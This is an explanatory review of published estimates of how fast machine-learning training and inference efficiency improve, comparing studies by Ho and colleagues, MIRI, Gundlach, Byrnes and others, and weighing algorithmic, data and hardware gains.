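The earliest measurements of algorithmic progress in machine learning used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of open-source image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, had fallen to a forty-fourth of the original amount. Cotra used the 16-month halving time from this study for her forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model and got 9 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for their estimate as 4 to 25 months. The 16-month figure lies well inside that interval, so the two results don't conflict.

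Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. Each model had a score, called its loss, for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year.

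The preprint gives that figure a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, but the version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a different interval. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, uses an interval calculated from updated data of 1.5-fold to 64-fold improvement a year, which corresponds to halving times of about 20 months to 2 months. Ho also reports that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, and that fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

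Compute contributed more to progress from 2014 to 2023 than better algorithms did. If the trend in algorithms held throughout that period, they improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Developers also increased physical compute about a millionfold. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold, with physical compute accounting for nearly 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

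Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in prediction among larger models, more text and better algorithms. Because the effect of each depends on the others, they averaged its contribution over every possible order of adding the three. Larger models and more text together accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40%. For example, algorithms accounted for about 19% of the improvement from a simple 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 5% from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 a year later.

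Algorithms' share fell mainly because developers began to spend much more on compute, so a small share doesn't mean that algorithms were improving slowly. When Ho and colleagues compared algorithmic progress before and after various dates between 2016 and 2020, it always looked faster afterwards, though usually only slightly.

The 22,000-fold figure needs more caution, since no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They warn that some new methods may do little for small models, so their trend isn't good evidence that anyone could now train a tiny model to match a very large one.

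### Newer estimates

Studies of later models have produced higher estimates. Few benchmarks, or standard tests, can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right on most of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

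They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The number k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To find k without confusing it with b, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same methods and training data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about six times.

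This estimate depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The study's overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold. A version of the direct method gave about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400 times.

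The newer study also attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed fixed. That is more than half of the total, compared with at most 40% for algorithms in the 2012–2023 study. However, the range for the fixed-compute figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so either compute or algorithms and data could have contributed most. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates a similar split in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, with best guesses of 6.3-fold a year for software and 4.5-fold for compute.

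The highest widely cited figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines is a 16-fold fall in compute a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement is nearly 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

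As a check, MIRI compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The second came out about seven and a half months after the first and did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which would be about a 40-fold reduction over a year. But it also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and costs more to use, so extra inference compute offsets part of the saving in training compute.

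In his review, Ho finds that the published intervals for improvement in initial training together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. These include the interval from a study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who estimated threefold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, but it covers all training compute, and he suggests it could easily change.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Interval or range |
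|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers | 1.7-fold | no figure |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models to 2023, initial training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, mostly initial training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable language models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
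| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier language models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Lifland | Judgement from several estimates | 6.3-fold | no figure |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho still thinks that a gain of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different methods support the same conclusion. But several of the studies rely on Epoch AI's own data, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence. He also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year.

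More recent papers still use these measurements. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, uses the older halving times of about eight or nine months for its baseline. The two papers could give readers very different ideas of how fast algorithms improve, even though neither reports a new measurement of training efficiency.

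### Why the estimates disagree

The MIRI figure and the lower ones partly measure different things. Suppose one developer reaches a new level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a rival reaches it with 5 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the compute. That doesn't mean the rival could now use 10²⁶ FLOP to get a model that would have taken the first developer 2 × 10²⁷. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, the highest level that any model has reached.

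In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took about 3% as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, which gives a gain of more than thirtyfold but leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Distillation also doesn't let a developer with the same budget go beyond the large model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate, while MIRI counted them because distillation does reduce the compute needed to catch up.

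Fast catch-up means people will soon need much less hardware to reproduce a system somebody else has built, but it is weaker evidence that the first human-level system will need little hardware.

The direct method is also less reliable because it compares so few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This is probably because xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did, since a fivefold fall in compute needs every month would amount to a fall of about 244 million-fold in a year. MIRI's estimate for one level of capability was also extreme, at about 30,000-fold a year. The median of 16 is more trustworthy than the weighted average of 60 because extreme results affect it less.

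The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training, in which developers further train a model that has learned to predict text, for example to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. The 2012–2023 study left out post-training. Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI, in its list of work on *AI software progress*, describes the improvement as comparable to the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Estimates that include some of this gain should be higher, even if initial training methods have kept improving at the old rate.

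Nobody has a good measurement of how fast post-training improves, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. Multiplying this by about threefold for initial training gives about ninefold a year, close to Ho's best guess, but he doubts that Anthropic meant its figure to be taken seriously. Missing data can also make progress look too fast, because newer models appear more efficient than they are if researchers count the benefits of post-training but not the compute it used.

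Developers can also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. The models' scores then rise faster than their ability to do other work, so researchers overestimate progress. Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction, since newer models also get better at other tasks.

Whitfill (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Under the equation from the 2024 study, Anthropic, xAI and a university all have the same algorithms in the same year. But their software differs, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

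If developers with better algorithms also use more training text, their models do better for both reasons, but the equation's estimate of the text's effect includes both gains, so its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less text because they feel less need for it, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

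There is good evidence that developers differ in how efficiently they train models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, shared technical progress and each developer's private technology. Below the frontier, shared and private advances contributed about equally to efficiency. At the frontier, private technology mattered less and scale mattered more.

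Whitfill also roughly estimates how large the error could be. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, other researchers found that β, the exponent for training text, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' value is about 0.04. The doubling time for text is (β/q) ln 2, so the experimental value would make it about nine times longer. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute needs would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Algorithms would then improve only about 12% a year, more slowly than chips.

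Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues left E out of the equation they fitted, because they couldn't estimate it well. Leaving out E amounts to assuming that more text could remove all of the loss. Extra text then appears to reduce the loss only slowly, so the estimate of β is too small. But the estimate of q is too small for the same reason, and the ratio β/q changes much less. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out E made no practical difference to their doubling times. Correcting β alone therefore probably exaggerates the error, although the bias Whitfill describes could still be large.

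Estimating k within families of similar models, as the Rosetta Stone study did, avoids part of the problem but leaves only twelve models. Experiments avoid more of it, because researchers choose how much compute each method gets. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by the MIT researcher Hans Gundlach, estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Earlier experiments by his group implied 2.23-fold a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP, though their largest run used about 10¹⁸. These figures are lower partly because they count fewer kinds of improvement. The 1.6-fold estimate leaves out better data and any gain that appears only in larger models.

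It is therefore reasonable to estimate that algorithms for initial training improved about threefold a year up to 2023, but the margin of error is wide. The rate since then could plausibly be higher if post-training is included. The 16- to 60-fold range applies only to catching up with models that already exist.

The difference becomes large within a few years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a training run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP in five years to get the same result, and an RTX 4090 at peak speed would take about 16 years to finish it. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the run would need 10²⁰ FLOP, and the same card could finish in two weeks. The second calculation is a poor forecast because it assumes that the savings continue at every scale down to a single gaming PC. Still, no disagreement about chip prices makes nearly as much difference.

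### The cost of running a finished model

Better methods also reduce inference compute, and researchers usually measure this reduction through prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The paper focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

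The price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12-fold a year on problems modelled on AIME, a mathematics competition. It also fell about 5-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but with only 13 data points, the uncertainty interval includes no fall.

Companies can also cut prices by accepting smaller profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices near cost. These prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. They then divided these figures by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the price of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year. That left gains of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, with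 90% intervals of roughly 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8.

The result depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. With all open-weight models instead of only the best value ones, the adjusted figure for mathematics is 1.9-fold. For the science questions it is 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities that these tests don't measure. That explanation is reasonable, but the threefold figure then describes the best value available on two benchmarks, not a typical model.

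Prices can fall much faster than algorithms improve. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate also varied widely with ability. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

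*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the threefold gain in inference as agreeing with the older estimates for training, and pools them. The numbers are close, but they cover different years, and the newer estimates for training don't match the inference figure. Developers can also use 10 to 100 times as much compute in training to make a model that needs only about a tenth as much to run. Some of the reduction in inference compute therefore comes from extra training compute, and multiplying the two rates would count that part twice.

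Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. The cost of achieving a record score on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. Over time, a fixed set of chips could therefore run more copies of a system with a given ability, but fewer copies of the current best system.

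## What the algorithmic gains consist of and how they compare with hardware

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the same hardware should be able to train an equally good model in a third of the time each year, but only if new methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Researchers who have tried to break down the gains find that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs and better data. The core algorithms seem to have improved much more slowly since 2018.

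### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for roughly the decade to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

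Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%. The largest gains were a little under twofold, including those from moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer and from using Adam, a training method that chooses a separate step size for each parameter.

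These gains also overlapped. When the team put four older components back at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results would give 3.43 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts from the same period work well together, so an old part hurts efficiency more in a new model than in one from its own period. Multiplying separate gains, as the XLab study did, can therefore overstate the total.

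The complete modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research: factors of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The four factors multiply to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

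An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory of what it has read from each step to the next. A Transformer doesn't have to compress the text this way, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L = E + a/C^α

L and E mean the same as in Ho and colleagues' equation, C is the training compute, and the numbers a and α differ between designs. If the exponents are α_T for the Transformer and α_L for the LSTM, then matching a Transformer trained with C FLOP takes an LSTM G × C FLOP, where

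G = K × C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

and K is a constant. With equal exponents, G would be the same for every training run. The Transformer's exponent turned out to be larger, so its advantage grows with compute. It was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, which works out at about 2.6 times more advantage for every tenfold increase in compute. When the team compared modern Transformers with 2017-style ones, the exponents were almost the same, so the smaller refinements since then seem to help about equally at every size tested.

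Developers also corrected a mistake in how they divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so a run with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers found that the earlier mistake arose partly because Kaplan's team used small models and didn't count some of the parameters.

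The mistake also matters little near the sizes that Kaplan's team tested, but more at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2023, and almost 10 for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their frontier for 2025. They get these sizes from a trend for notable models, and the largest runs of those years were much bigger.

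At the 2023 size, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers brought a 725-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 7,000-fold, a third of the gain that Ho and colleagues found. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 89% of the 7,000-fold gain when measured in logarithms.

Most of this gain would not have come on fixed hardware. To explain why, Byrnes imagines in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. An LSTM would need more and more extra compute to match them, so efficiency relative to LSTMs would keep rising even though nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern Transformers with mixture of experts rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs simply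 because training runs keep growing. These models' advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the statistical estimate contains this error. The commenter argued that models of many sizes have come out in different years since 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the equation should show no progress. That is right in principle, but the commenter conceded that the largest models are mostly the newest, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. Ho now accepts in his review for Epoch AI that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of inventions.

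### Ten years of algorithms and ten years of chips

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimates with Moore's law, under which a doubling every two years gives a 32-fold improvement in ten years. That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain they estimate from algorithms. But for small training runs they estimate that algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, so hardware improved more.

The two versions of their paper differ on how small the runs have to be. The first gives the 20-fold gain for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the revised version gives it for 10¹⁶. The revised figure fits the measured gaps much better, and Gundlach later estimated a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law would give about 45-fold over those eleven years. An RTX 4090 at peak speed could do 10¹⁶ FLOP in two minutes and 10¹⁸ in less than three and a half hours. Hardware gains therefore exceeded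 algorithmic gains over the whole period only for training runs that are tiny by today's standards.

The comparison at the frontier depends on a long extrapolation. According to Ho, the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. A result for 10²³ FLOP is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and six beyond the largest LSTM run. The Transformer's advantage at 10²³ FLOP is about 13,000-fold if it grows 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, but only about 1,600-fold if it grows twofold.

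The revised paper lowers the total gain up to 2023 from about 7,000-fold to 3,360-fold, and its sensitivity checks give gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even the lowest figure is equivalent to 75% growth a year, faster than chips have improved.

The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers took years to find good settings for Transformers, while few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Turning off a standard LSTM technique that randomly disables connections during training reduced a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Earlier studies disagree on whether the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly models improve with scale, depend on the design. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues found similar exponents for several translation models, including one that combined the two designs.

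The extrapolation can be partly checked at the scale of 2017, where the fitted curves imply that Transformers were 91 times as efficient as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 times, and the XLab study 20 to 50, so the extrapolation may already be too high there. Byrnes also finds it odd that the paper explains nearly all of the estimated gain while leaving out methods that must have contributed, such as those for handling long texts. The experiments could hardly have measured the effect of these methods, because they used passages of only 128 tokens. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows within the tested range is much firmer than the estimate of its size at 10²³ FLOP.

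Chinchilla scaling is a better example of an invention that small experiments would miss than the Transformer, whose sixfold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is hard to overlook. Byrnes suggests that the earlier, mistaken scaling rule lasted until 2022 because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large runs.

### Better data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain his own best guess of a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

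Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also cites developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he thinks most of it came from large AI developers.

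He admits that he is relying on experience and offers little detailed evidence. Spending on data shows only that developers think the data is worth buying, and some of that spending is for new abilities rather than lower training costs. But he proposes a good test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

An experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, did roughly this in 2026. The team took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from a much larger crawl of the web, which its makers had filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.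 Loss on different texts isn't comparable, so the team scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together these would give a 44-fold gain if they multiplied fully, but a model with both the newest data and the newest recipe was only about 15 times as efficient as one with the oldest of each, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. The compute savings from data and recipes therefore clearly overlap. The team still describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

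The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection. The team thinks this is because the benchmarks consist of ordinary English prose, so a coding test might have ranked the collections differently.

Better data may matter less in large training runs than in small ones. A small model can't learn much, so useless text is a serious waste, whereas a large model may do better with plenty of mediocre text than with repeated passes through a little good text. Small experiments also understate the value of model changes meant to keep large training runs from failing. The ratio of data's contribution to model design's might therefore be well below three at the frontier. The experiments didn't include synthetic data or examples written by experts, which could raise the ratio.

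Better data can't explain much of the 22,000-fold gain, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text. Byrnes points out that data chosen to improve reasoning or knowledge helps only slightly with such prediction. Data should matter much more in estimates that use benchmark scores, such as MIRI's, so scale dependence and better data mostly explain different measurements. Ho thinks data is also the better explanation for the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

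A better text collection immediately helps a developer with fixed hardware, unlike the Transformer's growing advantage. But the newer collections in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and developers can filter the same text only so many times. Making new text with AI requires additional compute.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes a factor of up to 3 to mixture of experts and a combined factor of less than 1.5 to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied. He allows another factor of 2 for everything they left out, and multiplying the three gives about 9.

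His estimate here covers only part of software progress. He counts data separately, along with methods for handling long texts, though he doesn't know how much those methods contribute. He also separates out changes that give models new abilities, such as training them to reason step by step, and engineering that fits a program to particular chips. Such engineering can save a lot, but its gains can't grow exponentially forever, because a chip can't exceed its maximum speed.

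Engineering gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and communication between them reduces this to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold gain from software. But the developer is only using its chips as well as before, so anyone who has already counted all the new chips as extra compute would be counting the same gain again. Byrnes suspects that this helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. But Byrnes has no inside knowledge of how Amodei reached the number, and says he has never trained a language model.

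One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. The commenter said that one of the others, Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, roughly halves the compute needed. A coauthor replied that Muon and many of the others came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. That answers the objection to the paper, but Byrnes's estimate runs to 2026, so the objection still applies to it. If Muon alone is worth a factor of 2, it accounts for all the gain he allowed for untested methods.

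The same commenter said that developers used 30% of a chip's peak speed on a single GPU in 2019, and 38 to 43% on 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers apparently did a great deal of work just to keep larger clusters from becoming less efficient. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote his section on engineering.

Byrnes was less impressed by the commenter's example of Gopher, a family of DeepMind models from 2021. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test, which the commenter took as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Either better algorithms or the additional book text could explain the result, and since the more efficient family was also the oldest, the example provides little evidence about progress over time.

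Another commenter thought Byrnes classified the gains incorrectly. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, so it could count as an efficiency gain. It also makes new kinds of training data useful, so there may be no good way to separate the method's contribution from the data's. Byrnes's tenfold limit is most useful as an estimate for a network's initial training and isn't comparable to estimates that include reasoning.

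### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, comes close to testing software on fixed hardware. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to 124 million parameters, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. They all train on the same text, so faster times must come from better methods or better engineering.

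Gundlach analysed the contest and found a total gain of about 30-fold. Nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The starting program was already well optimised, so engineering may have mattered more in earlier years. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP and classify the improvements, and changes to the network's design appeared to contribute most.

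He gets his estimate that algorithms improve 1.61-fold a year by spreading this total over the seven years since GPT-2. Counting only the two years of the contest would give a rate of more than fivefold a year. The longer period gives a better idea of how fast the field's knowledge grew, because the starting program was similar to GPT-2 and contestants could use anything that researchers had discovered since.

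Gundlach finds the contest's rate of 1.61-fold a year suspiciously close to the 1.58-fold that his team estimated for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two rates agree less than this suggests, because the team's includes the switch to Transformers and the contest started with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, when both cover improvements to Transformers, the team's experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, or 30% a year, while the contest's rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach thinks his team probably missed some innovations, and that contestants also found tricks that work only for this task. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, expects some of the contestants' tricks not to work in larger models, although the gains have been similar in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

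The contest shows that people can greatly reduce the compute needed for a fixed training task without better chips. It can't show how fast the whole field would improve if its hardware stopped growing, because contestants could borrow methods that others had developed on larger machines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether future algorithmic progress could bring about a rapid takeoff while the world's total compute stayed constant.

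### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at what he estimates was $8 per chip per hour. Seven years later, his program nanochat trained a model that did equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, which means it halved about every nine months.

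Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's measured trend of 30% a year, extended over seven years |
| Better core algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's guess, within his tenfold limit |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's guess |
| Total | 600 | Karpathy's two cost figures |

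The total is observed, although the cost of GPT-2 is reconstructed from rental prices. The hardware factor comes from a general trend, not from the machines in the example. Gundlach compared those machines directly and got a factor of about 11, but he used a speed for the H100 that assumes it can skip half the numbers. With the ordinary 16-bit speed and the $3 an hour implied by nanochat's cost, the factor is about 6, so Byrnes's figure looks reasonable.

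That leaves a factor of about 100 for software, and how to divide it is much less certain. To estimate engineering's contribution, Gundlach compared the cost of GPT-2 with that of an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024. After he allowed a factor of 10 for hardware and 3 for fewer operations, a factor of a little over 2 remained. This seems to support Byrnes's figure of 2.5, but if hardware contributed only a factor of 6, the remainder would be about 4. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four.

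Gundlach estimates that better text yields a gain of 2 to 4 times for the same amount of text. The gain can reach 10 times or more when better use of the text is also counted. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times or more, and the model would have learned more per FLOP from reading a larger collection once. Byrnes's factor of 8 is plausible only if "better data" includes both kinds of improvement. Otherwise, part of the gain should be credited to training methods.

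His factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40. In the experiment on Patel's website, the two together gave only a 15-fold gain between 2019 and 2025. The experiment used different tests, smaller runs and less finely tuned recipes than nanochat, so the figures needn't match, but the difference is another reason not to rely much on the individual factors.

Even so, software clearly contributed more than hardware in this case. Over seven years, software contributed a factor of 100, or about 1.9-fold a year, compared with a factor of 6, or about 1.3-fold a year, from hardware. The core algorithms alone contributed a factor of 5, slightly less than hardware.

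### When algorithms improve faster than hardware

The growth rates are easier to compare side by side. The last column extends each rate to ten years and is not a forecast.

| What improves | Growth per year | Factor in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, most studies | 26–49% | 10–54 |
| Model recipes in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 24% | 9 |
| Core algorithms since 2018, by Byrnes's estimate | about 30% | 14 |
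| Model recipes and data together, runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 57% | 91 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, spread over seven years | 61% | 117 |
| Algorithms from 2012 to 2023, runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, by Gundlach's estimate | 58% | 97 |
| The same at the frontier, in the first version by Gundlach and colleagues | 123% | about 3,000 |
| Language-model algorithms from 2012 to 2023, by Ho and colleagues' estimate | 170% | about 20,000 |

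From 2012 to 2023, algorithms improved faster than hardware for all but the smallest training runs, because that period includes the switch to Transformers. Algorithms have also reduced the total cost of reproducing an older model's test scores faster than hardware has, if "algorithms" includes better data. At the frontier the difference is very large, but the algorithmic gain comes mostly from using a few old inventions in ever larger runs, and its size depends on the extrapolation.

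In training runs of a fixed size, the core algorithms have probably not improved faster than chips since 2018. Two of the estimates put their progress at 24 to 30% a year, about as fast as chips or slightly slower. The speedrun suggests that they improved somewhat faster than chips, but partly through tricks that suit only one task. The errors in these estimates are too large to tell which improved faster.

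Cheaper chips also help more dependably. A chip with twice the performance per dollar roughly halves the cost of any training run that suits it, whereas a scale-dependent method gives its full benefit only to developers who can afford large runs. If training runs stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Further gains would have to come from better data, small refinements or another design that makes better use of the same compute.

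## What transistor switching speed shows

Chip prices and algorithmic efficiency affect what a human-level program would cost, but they don't show how fast it would think. Many people who believe existing hardware is enough argue that a machine with the right software could think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person, because a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most.

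### Transistors and neurons

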